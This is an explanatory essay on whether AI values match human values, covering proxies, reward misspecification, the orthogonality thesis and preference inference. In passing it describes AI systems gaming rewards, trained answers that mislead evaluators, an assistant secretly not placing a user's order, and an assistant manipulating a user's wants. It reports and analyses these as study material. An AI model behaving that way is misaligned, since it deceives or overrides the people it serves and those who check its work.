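# Whether machine values match human values, and what gap partial alignment leaves

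## What it means for machine values to match human values

AI alignment is the field that tries to build artificial intelligence systems whose goals fit what people want. It draws on computer science, philosophy and economics, and covers both today's chatbots and software agents and the far more capable systems that companies may build later. The textbook chapter *Deep Learning and Ethics* (2023) gives three reasons why this is hard. People struggle to define their values completely and correctly, engineers struggle to encode those values as a model's objective, and the model may not learn to carry out even a well-encoded objective. People commonly assume, often without saying so, that these difficulties will shrink on their own because a system that is intelligent enough, or has learned enough from human writing, will come to want roughly what people want. Judging that assumption first requires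 defining what in a machine would have to match what in people.

### Instruction, reward, objective and values

Suppose a family uses a software assistant to order groceries, book appointments and run the heating, and a parent gives it the instruction to keep the family healthy. The company behind the assistant had trained it with a reward, a number that training adjusts the system to increase. Suppose the company calculated that number from steps, hours of sleep and resting heart rate, as measured by fitness wristbands. The objective the assistant acquired from this training might be good health, or it might be good wristband readings, which could also be achieved by putting a wristband on the dog. The family values health, but also things nobody mentioned, such as the grandmother's independence, cake on birthdays and a teenager's privacy.

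"Objective" here means whatever a system's choices in fact promote, whether its designers specified it or the system acquired it in training. The term does not imply feelings or consciousness. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, similarly says that a system has a goal when attributing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. This is typically the case when the system steers towards certain states in many different situations and keeps to them despite disturbances. By this definition, a chess program can have the goal of capturing the opponent's queen.

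The wristband score is a proxy, a simpler or imperfect objective that stands in for the true one. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) relays a classification of how proxies go wrong. A misweighted proxy tracks the right properties but gives them the wrong relative importance, as when the assistant counts both longevity and enjoyment but trades away every dessert for a few extra days of life. An "ontological" error substitutes a different property for the intended one, such as steps for fitness. An error of scope measures the right property over too small a domain, such as the family's health on weekdays only. A coarser distinction separates tradeoff proxies, which include every feature people value but weigh them differently than people do, from subset proxies, which leave some features out, as the wristband score leaves out privacy.

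An incomplete proxy is not necessarily dangerous. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), how dangerous an omission is depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system. For example, a score that leaves out privacy does little harm in an assistant that can only suggest recipes, but it does more harm in one that can read everyone's messages.

### Where a language model's objective could come from

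Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust a large neural network on an enormous quantity of text until it predicts well how an incomplete passage continues. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that success at this task does not make the model safe or good at other tasks. A second stage therefore steers the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, the developer turns their choices into a reward function, and further training shifts the model towards answers that earn more reward. Constitutional AI builds written principles into the training. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says this reduces reliance on narrow reward signals, but finds no proof in the experiments it cites that the method works for long tasks.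 The model could acquire an objective at any of these points. Pretraining text is full of people pursuing goals, and a model that continues such text well may reproduce that behaviour. Feedback favours the answers raters liked, the effect of written principles depends on how training shapes the model's interpretation of them, and users then add their own instructions. Developers do not write the finished objective into the network, so they have to infer it from the model's behaviour and from what they can understand of its internals.

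Researchers call it reward misspecification when training rewards something other than what the designers want. They call it goal misgeneralisation when a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training but not in new situations.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples of two ways training can produce unintended behaviour. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. The fault was in what the training rewarded. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Rewarding the coin was a sensible choice, but throughout training the agent could earn that reward just by going to the same spot.

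The wristband on the dog is an example of a misspecified reward. Suppose instead that a doctor had scored the assistant's training accurately, but every healthy meal in the training data had a green label. The assistant might then have learned the objective of buying green labels, and nobody would notice until it came across a cake with one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* advises tracing a failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction before blaming the objective, partly because these two faults need different repairs.

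### Three definitions of misalignment

Writers on AI risk disagree about what "misaligned" describes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists three definitions. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned "if they are undesirable from a human perspective"; Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, had already used the word similarly. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applies it to behaviour, and defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises specifically from problems with a system's objectives. Dung calls a system aligned if its goals conform to what its designers want it to do.

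Incompetence alone does not count as misalignment under any of these definitions. Carlsmith imagines a system built to make money on the stock market that loses money because it misjudged a share price. Nobody intended the loss, but the system was still trying to make money, as its designer wanted. He concedes that he has no rigorous way to tell faults in a system's objectives from other faults, and doubts that the distinction is always deep.

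The definitions give different results for a case in one of Carlsmith's footnotes. Bob is a paperclip maximiser, an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips, and he builds Fred, who is one too. For Carlsmith, Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as he keeps trying to maximise paperclips, even if doing so kills Bob. Fred is also aligned under Dung's definition, because he has the goal his designer wanted him to have. Under Ngo and Bales's definition, Fred is badly misaligned, because a world given over to paperclips is undesirable from a human perspective. The same difference arises in more ordinary cases. If a supplement manufacturer sets out to build a health assistant that sells as many pills as possible, and succeeds, the assistant is aligned according to Carlsmith and Dung and quite possibly misaligned according to Ngo and Bales.

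Much of this disagreement is over whose wishes set the standard, and it causes fewer problems once a writer names the people concerned. Misalignment can then mean a difference between a system's objective and what those people want it to pursue. This difference can be small. Thorstad's example is a system that places slightly too much value on situations in which humans drink green tea, which is misaligned in the strict sense but would worry few people. Partial alignment is a match that holds only for some values, in some situations or to some degree of accuracy. Residual mismatch is the difference that remains after alignment training or design, and how much of it would be dangerous is a separate dispute.

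### Sharing a person's values and doing what the person asks

An AI assistant can be called "aligned" because it shares a user's values or because it tries to do what the user asks, and these can conflict. For example, a woman who cares a great deal about her health might have a bad day and ask her assistant to order cigarettes. An assistant that shares her values might refuse, or secretly not place the order, while one that tries to do what she asks will buy them. People who say that AI should have human values do not always notice that they have chosen the first meaning over the second.

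Dung treats the technical alignment problem as that of getting a system to do what its designers ask. He distinguishes this from the ethical alignment problem of deciding which values, or whose, a system should ultimately serve. Solving the technical problem alone would not make AI beneficial, because a system faithful to malicious designers could be extremely harmful. Good behaviour also does not prove that a system's goals are the right ones. A person may comply because someone has leverage over them, and designers might likewise control a system whose goals they would reject.

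"Sharing" values is ambiguous. Dung notes that if two friends each have the goal "I get the last piece of cake", their goals are worded the same but the friends are rivals. Similarly, an assistant that literally copied a family's wish for comfort and a long life would want those things for itself. In a match worth having, the assistant promotes the same outcomes as the family does, for the same people.

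### Why "human values" is unsettled

It is equally unclear what counts as a person's values. Most mornings the father in this household takes a pastry and leaves the fruit. When asked, he says he would prefer to eat fruit. After thinking about his own father's heart attack, he concludes that he ought to change, but without a machine nagging him. The family also has a rule that nobody comments on anybody else's plate. The assistant would act differently at breakfast depending on whether it followed his choices, his stated preference, his reflective judgement or the household's norm.

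Chang's *Aligning AI with Human Values* describes the aim as alignment with "our best considered judgments about what is and is not valuable". But people's considered judgements differ. A grandmother may decide on reflection that butter is worth its drawbacks, while someone else decides that it isn't. Because people differ, LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve it. In his account, a system can perform almost perfectly and transparently and still be misaligned because it serves one group at the expense of others.

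Much of the research literature leaves all this open. In an analysis that appeared in August 2026, Smart and colleagues started with four heavily cited papers on human feedback and AI assistants, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that treated values as a central concern. Two of five annotators read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% used principles, and 91% named no particular group whose values the system should follow.

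The 82% describes research on human feedback better than it describes the whole field, because papers that cite such research will lean towards preferences, which are what the feedback method collects. The annotators also agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, with a kappa of 0.22 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact 79% depends a good deal on what counts as a definition. Another review supports the broad picture. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers, most of them from a database search, and judged the definitions of value alignment to be "diverse and often shallow", where authors gave any.

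### The critique of preference matching

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences cannot bear this weight. They call the dominant approach "preferentist" and break it into four theses:

- People act, approximately, so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a utility function (a single number for each outcome) can represent those preferences.
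- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- Aligning a system with one person means having it satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- Aligning it with many people means having it do the same for their combined preferences.

The approach has a good deal going for it. It is the bedrock of modern economics, and well-known theorems show that a utility function can represent any ordering of outcomes that obeys certain axioms. It also gives engineers something to compute. A common model of choice, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of choosing an option c depend on its expected utility:

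$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Choices are random at β = 0, and when β is large the person nearly always chooses what they prefer. If the father takes the pastry on 73% of mornings and β is 1, the model assigns a pastry one more unit of utility for him than fruit.

The same choices also fit other explanations. A man who prefers fruit by one unit but systematically chooses against his preference (β = −1) would also take the pastry 73% of the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out such perverse readings. Real people do not choose perversely, but they do depart from their preferences in systematic ways. For example, they respond to how a choice is framed and weigh losses more heavily than gains. An assistant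 that infers values from behaviour needs a correct theory of these departures, or it will infer the wrong values.

Some of the objections would stand even if the inference worked. A person may not have settled how much of the grandmother's independence to trade for her safety, but a single utility number assumes a fixed trade-off. People also construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences change over time and between contexts, which makes them a poor fixed target for an assistant with a wide range of tasks. Expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. If a parent would like to read the teenager's messages, an assistant that matches the parent's preferences treats that wish as a reason to do it.

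Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that a system should follow normative standards suited to its social role, negotiated and agreed on by the people affected. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. This works well for the teenager's messages, since a good family nurse would not read them either. How it would work when families, doctors and regulators disagree about the role is less clear. A developer would also still have to turn the agreed standards into something that training can reward, which would mean relying on proxies again. They present their work as a critical review and research agenda, not a decisive argument. Their critique is strongest against the idea that preferences simply are values, and it still allows choices and ratings to count as one kind of evidence about what people value.

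### Guaranteed, likely, close enough

Someone who expects capable AI systems to share human values may be making any of three claims. The first is that capability, or learning from people, guarantees a match. A single possible system that is highly capable and indifferent to people would refute this, even if nobody ever built it. The second is that a match is likely, given how developers actually train their systems. Judging this claim takes evidence about training methods and the values that models turn out to have, since a merely possible counterexample cannot refute it. The third is that the match will be close enough. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith does not require "complete alignment", by which he means extreme motivational perfection, for the problem to count as solved. How much imperfection is acceptable depends on which values are missing and what the system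 can do. A rough match may be ample for an assistant that plans menus but far too little for one that decides who in the house gets medical treatment.

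## Whether greater intelligence brings human values

The claim that capability guarantees a match usually rests on a simple thought: a machine clever enough to outwit everyone would also be clever enough to see that cruelty is wrong. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Moral truths exist, and they do not depend on what anyone thinks about them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these truths.
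3. Discovering them would move the agent to act on them, strongly enough to override its other goals.
4. The truths agree with what people value.

If all four hold, developers need not worry about a system's initial objective, because enough intelligence will correct it. If any of them fails, that correction is no longer guaranteed.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

The best-known challenge to this argument is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) wrote in *The Superintelligent Will* that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a step towards something else. Calling the axes orthogonal means that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. There are some odd exceptions. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory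 for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that someone with this skill can have very strange preferences. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers agony next Tuesday to the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner. Anyone who says the man cannot be intelligent is using the word to mean more than planning skill, but planning skill is what makes a system powerful.

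### The paperclip maximiser as an existence argument

The standard example of such an agent is the paperclip maximiser, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. In the usual story, a superintelligent maximiser turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. The story is meant as a counterexample to the claim that greater intelligence guarantees human values, not as a forecast.

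But describing an exception does not show that it could exist. People can also describe a brilliant engineer who believes that 2 + 2 = 5, and such a person's bridges would fall down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, offers a reason to think the paperclip maximiser is different. In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article, he imagines aliens who credibly offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to earn the money. They would estimate how many paperclips each plan would yield and look for a plan with a high number. A paperclip maximiser does the same without being paid. In symbols, it chooses the plan

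$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$$

where U is the number of paperclips and the expression on the right is the number to expect if the agent follows plan π. To forecast the results of a plan, an agent needs to know about metallurgy, markets and human psychology. None of these facts change if U counts healthy children instead.

*Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument using the example of tiny titanium cubes. A man who must sell cubes to feed his family will not stop just because he finds them boring. Likewise, a machine that picks whatever action yields the most cubes has no reason to stop out of boredom, because boredom plays no part in how it picks.

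Yudkowsky distinguishes two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The weak version says that at least one possible agent design effectively pursues paperclips. The strong version adds that this agent need not be complicated, inefficient or contorted, because pursuing a goal is only as hard as working out how to achieve it. Some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong version would be false if, for example, a paperclip maximiser needed a blind spot to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and the blind spot made it worse at science.

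One argument for the weak version is the number of possible minds. If a million bits can describe a mind, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> candidates, and a claim about all of them has that many chances to be wrong. The Arbital article concedes that this also makes room for minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. The better evidence comes from mathematical models of ideal agents, which a designer can give any goal. But these models need unlimited or absurdly large amounts of computing power. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the Arbital article that they provide little evidence about efficiency, and he called 99% confidence in the thesis "clearly crazy" if it covers efficient agents. Perhaps only goals about a system's own sensory inputs work well in practice, or perhaps systems that simply want to expand their influence have an advantage. He thought human values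 were more likely than paperclips to be hard to pursue efficiently, which would be bad news.

Christiano also estimated the effect of a small inefficiency. Suppose two projects race to take over the world, and luck typically changes each one's productivity by a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. So the strong version could be slightly false without making much practical difference, but a large inefficiency would matter a great deal. The weak version is much easier to defend, and the case against a guarantee requires only that version.

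### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that a purely instrumental intelligence, one that only finds means to given ends, could have any goal. But they object to how this claim is used in the standard argument for existential risk (the risk of human extinction). In their reconstruction, the argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon argue that this does not follow, because the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes stepping back from a task to ask whether it is worth doing. The second concerns only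 instrumental intelligence.

Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. People who accept the risk argument expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They do not expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They see no reason why a program that can think about banks and off switches could not also think about ethics.

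Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent Go program can consider the statement that killing all humans is bad, but that considering a statement is different from accepting it. A more intelligent agent is, for example, less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the program will, other things being equal, reject the statement about killing all humans as false. Häggström also considers readings that do not depend on the program's goal, such as that killing everyone would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The program could accept this as a fact and still have no reason, given its goal, to care.

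Häggström's explanation of why reflection would rarely change a final goal is more important. To decide whether ecosystems are a better goal than paperclips, a paperclip maximiser needs a standard of "better". While it is still deciding, its standard is the number of paperclips, and switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer of them. As an exception, Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser does so, the AI promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser agrees because it still wants more paperclips when it makes the choice.

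The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that could see this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until something worthier came along. This answer is consistent, but it defends the thesis through its definition of a final goal and doesn't settle which of the two goals a real system would have. The argument also assumes that the agent has one definite final goal and judges changes to itself by that goal. People often don't seem to work this way. Bostrom suggests this may be because they don't know exactly what their final goals are, and he lists other reasons to change a goal, such as wanting to become more compassionate.

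Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals. They also need to show that reflection would improve those goals. People sometimes revise their goals, but this does not show that reflection would improve the goals of every possible agent.

### Whether moral knowledge would motivate a machine

Some moral realists, who believe there are objective moral truths, think these truths would lead a superintelligence to good values. They argue that it would master mathematics and logic, whose truths nobody can see or touch, so it would be odd if it could not grasp moral truths too. It would see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, just as a reasonable person sees that pain on a Tuesday matters. If seeing this necessarily motivates it to act accordingly, it will change what it pursues.

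In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung examines a careful form of this argument, which he credits to Häggström. It combines moral realism with the view that people can know moral truths and with moral internalism, which says that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and the figure for internalism was 41%. If the two views were independent, about 27% of specialists would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

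Dung grants the strong form of internalism and still rejects the conclusion. He argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and does not predict what moral knowledge will cause. An ethics professor might give superb advice and feel no pull to follow it. Internalists do not usually deny that she could exist, but they say that when she calls something wrong she does not really mean it, or lacks the concept. Similarly, a superintelligence might state that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies only that its statement was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting". Many internalists also hold weaker versions, on which moral judgement motivates only psychologically normal or practically rational agents, or other desires can override the motivation.

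A realist might answer that a machine like this does not fully understand morality, and that a real superintelligence would. Arbital permits that description, but the machine could still predict with great accuracy what humans will say and think about goodness, and its supposed lack of understanding would not make its other predictions or plans any worse. The orthogonality thesis also does not depend on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate. Bostrom points out that moral beliefs might motivate an agent but be outweighed by its other desires, or that an agent might become extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that would motivate it.

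The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, raises a more empirical objection. He suggests that learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation may depend on the same development as learning to respond to other features, and he cites evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, engineers might be unable to remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging its intelligence. Dung replies that understanding morality is different from being motivated by it. This reply counters the idea that a fully developed agent would reason its way out of its goals, but it is weaker against the possibility that a system acquires its goals and abilities together.

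Dung sees some evidence against that possibility in reinforcement learning, where developers can train a system to score highly on almost any reward. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points without playing the game as intended. But skill at one game is far from general intelligence, and Dung leaves open whether an arbitrary reward could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need. Another complication is that a system may acquire an objective different from its reward, as the agent that ignored the moved coin did.

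*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that intelligence cannot work without values. A real situation contains far too many possibilities for any computer to evaluate, so an agent needs some sense of what is relevant before it can think usefully. Philosophers call this the frame problem. Language models absorb such a sense from human writing, along with human values, and Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. Yet a sense of relevance need not be a moral sense. A person earning a million dollars per paperclip would soon learn to follow the price of wire and ignore irrelevant news. This person would still be using a human mind, however, and nobody knows how much of that mind's skill depends on its human values. How far learning from human text also instils human goals is a question about training.

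### Whether the moral truths would suit people

*Against Coercion* (2026) points out that if moral truths exist, and a superintelligence finds them and acts on them, it would follow objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. According to the paper, there is a "decent chance" that humans and AI would then agree, provided moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are. But a superintelligence could find moral truths and act on them without those truths matching human values.

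Suppose the family assistant discovers that everyone's suffering counts equally, regardless of distance or kinship. It might sell the family's car and the grandmother's piano to pay for strangers' malaria treatment. That could be the right thing to do, but it is hardly what the family values. In a more extreme case, Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not endorse that position, and that a superintelligence might reach the same conclusion. It might not need to harm anyone to bring extinction about. Dung comments that if extinction were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it. Perhaps so, but being right about this would not mean that the machine shared human values.

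A defender could answer that human values include what people would endorse on reflection, and that people who reflected long enough would discover the same truths. This answer works only if reflection would lead people to those truths and change what they care about, even if acting on the truths meant giving up their piano or going extinct. People also care about many things that are not moral, and the supplement to If Anyone Builds It uses humour as an example. An alien could learn to calculate exactly which jokes humans find funny without being amused. A machine that did everything morality required might have no reason to preserve comedy, unless morality requires respect for what people enjoy.

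### The obliqueness thesis

The discussion so far has treated an agent's goals as separable from its beliefs about how to reach them. Some critics of Yudkowsky's strong version doubt that real agents divide so neatly. Under their "obliqueness thesis", greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing all agents to the same ones, so values would lie at a slant to intelligence on Bostrom's graph.

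Greater intelligence may change an agent's goals, because goals depend on concepts and learning changes concepts. An agent that wants paperclips may learn enough physics to wonder whether a simulated paperclip counts, or one a few atoms wide. If its original goal doesn't settle the question, any answer it chooses will slightly change the goal. Intelligence may also push agents towards consistency. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink. A cleverer agent might notice this and adjust its preferences. Bostrom doubts that this pressure is very general, at least for inconsistent beliefs, because an agent may lose little if it never meets anyone out to exploit them.

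Another argument is that an agent's choices do not reveal its beliefs and values separately. Suppose one agent thinks there is a 20% chance of rain, and values having an umbrella in the rain at 50 units, having its hands free on a dry day at 10, and everything else at zero. Its expected value is 0.2 × 50 = 10 for taking the umbrella and 0.8 × 10 = 8 for leaving it. A second agent thinks the chance of rain is one in three, but values an umbrella in the rain at only 25. Its expected values are about 8.3 and 6.7. Both agents take the umbrella, and both rate it 1.25 times as highly as leaving it. If a forecast then doubles the odds of rain for each of them, the ratio becomes 2.5 for both. More generally, two agents will make the same choices if one thinks a state of the world more probable than the other does and cares proportionally less about what happens in it.

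This argument is weaker against an agent whose designers wrote the goal and the forecasting system as separate pieces of software, since they can inspect the software directly. It has more force for trained neural networks, which are not built in two separate parts. The obliqueness thesis is therefore a serious challenge to the strong version of orthogonality, and it makes a fully intelligent paperclip maximiser with a fixed goal seem less natural. But it does not guarantee that greater intelligence brings human values, because values that shift with intelligence need not shift towards human ones. A system that began with roughly human values could also drift away from them as it became more capable.

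### Possible, likely and nearly certain

The possibility of a misaligned superintelligence is easily mistaken for a likelihood, or even a near certainty. Bostrom says in a footnote that his orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and he concludes only that people cannot "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values they associate with wisdom. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* similarly takes the thesis to mean that great intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal. The name "orthogonality" suggests a stronger claim, which Bostrom's argument does not establish. Orthogonal variables in statistics are uncorrelated, so the name suggests that a system's intelligence gives no information about its goals.

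A common argument that AI will almost certainly lack human-friendly goals is that such goals make up a tiny fraction of all possible goals. If that fraction were one in a million, developers who drew a goal at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of a good one. But if their training methods produced a good goal 90% of the time, the fraction would be the same. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with both cases. Even the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that the thesis has no bearing on how hard it is to give an AI one goal or another. Their pessimism on that point rests on separate claims about training.

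Bostrom claims that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi would "probably" be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. This is plausible if programmers have to write the goal down, since a few lines of code define pi and nobody can do the same for human welfare. It is less obvious for systems that learn from human writing. Thorstad cites the argument that language models' good moral understanding makes them much less likely to exploit badly specified goals. That is a reason to think misalignment is less likely, but not that it is impossible. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests AI decisions on situations from science fiction, presents its results as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, on the grounds that systems approaching general intelligence seem to acquire common sense and that a paperclip catastrophe is therefore unlikely.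 But the thesis claims only that such an agent is possible, so showing that one is unlikely would not refute it.

Dung says that the risk of catastrophe is significant if superintelligence will probably arrive and giving it harmless goals proves very difficult, and he calls both strong assumptions. Arbital draws the hopeful conclusion from the thesis that people can build a benevolent AI, but also concludes that if they try and get it wrong, the AI will not decide to be benevolent anyway.

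## Whether learning from people brings human values

Developers train language models on human writing and human judgements, so many researchers expect the models' goals to end up much closer to people's than a paperclip maximiser's would be. Few expected AI to develop this way. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recounts that leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether anyone could get AI to understand human values. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso now says that a model trained on human text "understands human values fairly innately". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, goes further, writing that models "inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations" from this training.

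Garriga-Alonso's remark is about what models understand, while Amodei's is about what drives them. The argument for a match needs both, and it has three steps:

1. Human writing and human judgements contain human values.
2. A model trained on them learns those values.
3. The model comes to act on the values it has learned.

The material that models learn from contains human values, but only in the sense that a library does. The text that developers collect includes nurses' memoirs and advice on caring for an ageing parent, but also propaganda, scams and people gloating about revenge. Ratings of a model's answers are more selective, but they reflect what particular raters liked and could check. A model therefore has to distinguish evidence of what people value from evidence of people failing to live up to it.

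### One record of choices, four sets of values

Someone who sees only a person's choices has to infer both what the person wants and how the person gets from wants to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent the wants by a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number. They call the process that turns a reward function into behaviour the planner, p, and it includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. If π is what the person would do in every situation, any pair of p and R for which p(R) = π fits the evidence perfectly.

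Suppose the father in the household with the software assistant makes only two choices a day. He takes a pastry instead of fruit at breakfast, and he goes for a walk instead of watching television in the evening. The rational, perverse and indifferent readings of his choices in this table follow Armstrong and Mindermann's construction. His family would probably give the weak-willed reading.

| Reading | Pastry | Fruit | Walk | Television | How he chooses |
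|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Always takes the higher number |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Always takes the lower number |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule: pastry, then walk |
| Weak-willed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher number, except when there is pastry |

All four readings predict a pastry and a walk every day, so watching him for another year would not show which is right. But they imply very different kinds of help. On the rational reading, the assistant should keep buying pastries. On the perverse reading, it should throw them out and lock the front door in the evening. On the weak-willed reading, it should put the fruit where he can see it. If he is indifferent, nothing the assistant does matters to him.

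Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that preferring the simplest explanation tends to favour the silly readings over the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Once a programmer has a program that reproduces the father's choices, a few extra lines turn it into the rational or the indifferent reading, and two minus signs turn the rational reading into the perverse one. The weak-willed reading needs more code, because the program has to specify when his will fails and how badly. For a real person, it would also have to include such facts as why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support their conjecture with examples but do not prove it. Their results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could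 invent a language in which any chosen reading is short.

Hedging between the readings can reduce the worst-case loss but not eliminate it. Suppose a pastry could be worth 1 to the father and fruit −1, or the other way round. Serving the wrong one leaves him 2 units worse off than serving the right one. Tossing a coin leaves him 1 unit worse off on average in either case, and no other policy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result: if any reward function is possible, then for every policy there is a reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

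An assistant that can influence people also changes the evidence it learns from. Suppose ordinary help would give the father 10 units of what he wants, but the assistant could persuade him to crave something very easy to supply. Persuading him might be worth 100 units if the new craving counts as what he really wants, and 9 if it doesn't. Even if the assistant thinks there is only a 5% chance that the craving counts, it expects 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 9 = 13.55 units from persuading him, which is more than 10, so it persuades him. Armstrong and Mindermann derive this incentive in an appendix and do not think it requires ill will from the assistant.

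People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what humans tend to want and how they tend to err. One such assumption is that a man who eats a pastry while complaining about his cholesterol is probably giving in to temptation. Nobody can derive these assumptions from behaviour alone, and they are not entirely uniform. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

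A language model has much more evidence than a list of breakfasts, because people also write about their choices, regret them and criticise other people's. In practice this helps a great deal, since a model can learn to predict which choices people will call mistakes, and those predictions reflect the shared assumptions. Strictly speaking, the result still applies, because writing is behaviour too and every regret could be interpreted to mean its opposite. Developers also still have to decide whether the system should follow these judgements, and whose to use when people disagree.

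Looking inside the system that makes the choices can also provide evidence of its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he is probably bluffing. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. The two goals are opposites here, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could read the code to see which calculation she had made, but only if they knew what the variables stood for. That is much harder to establish for a brain or a neural network.

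### Understanding a value and being moved by it

Suppose the assistant overcomes these problems and can predict how every family member would judge any plan. It then knows what they value, but it might not act on those values. A con man who wants the grandmother's savings also needs to know what she cares about, and he may understand her better than her own children do. A system is motivated by a value only if it makes choices that promote it, even when that means giving something up or when nobody is checking.

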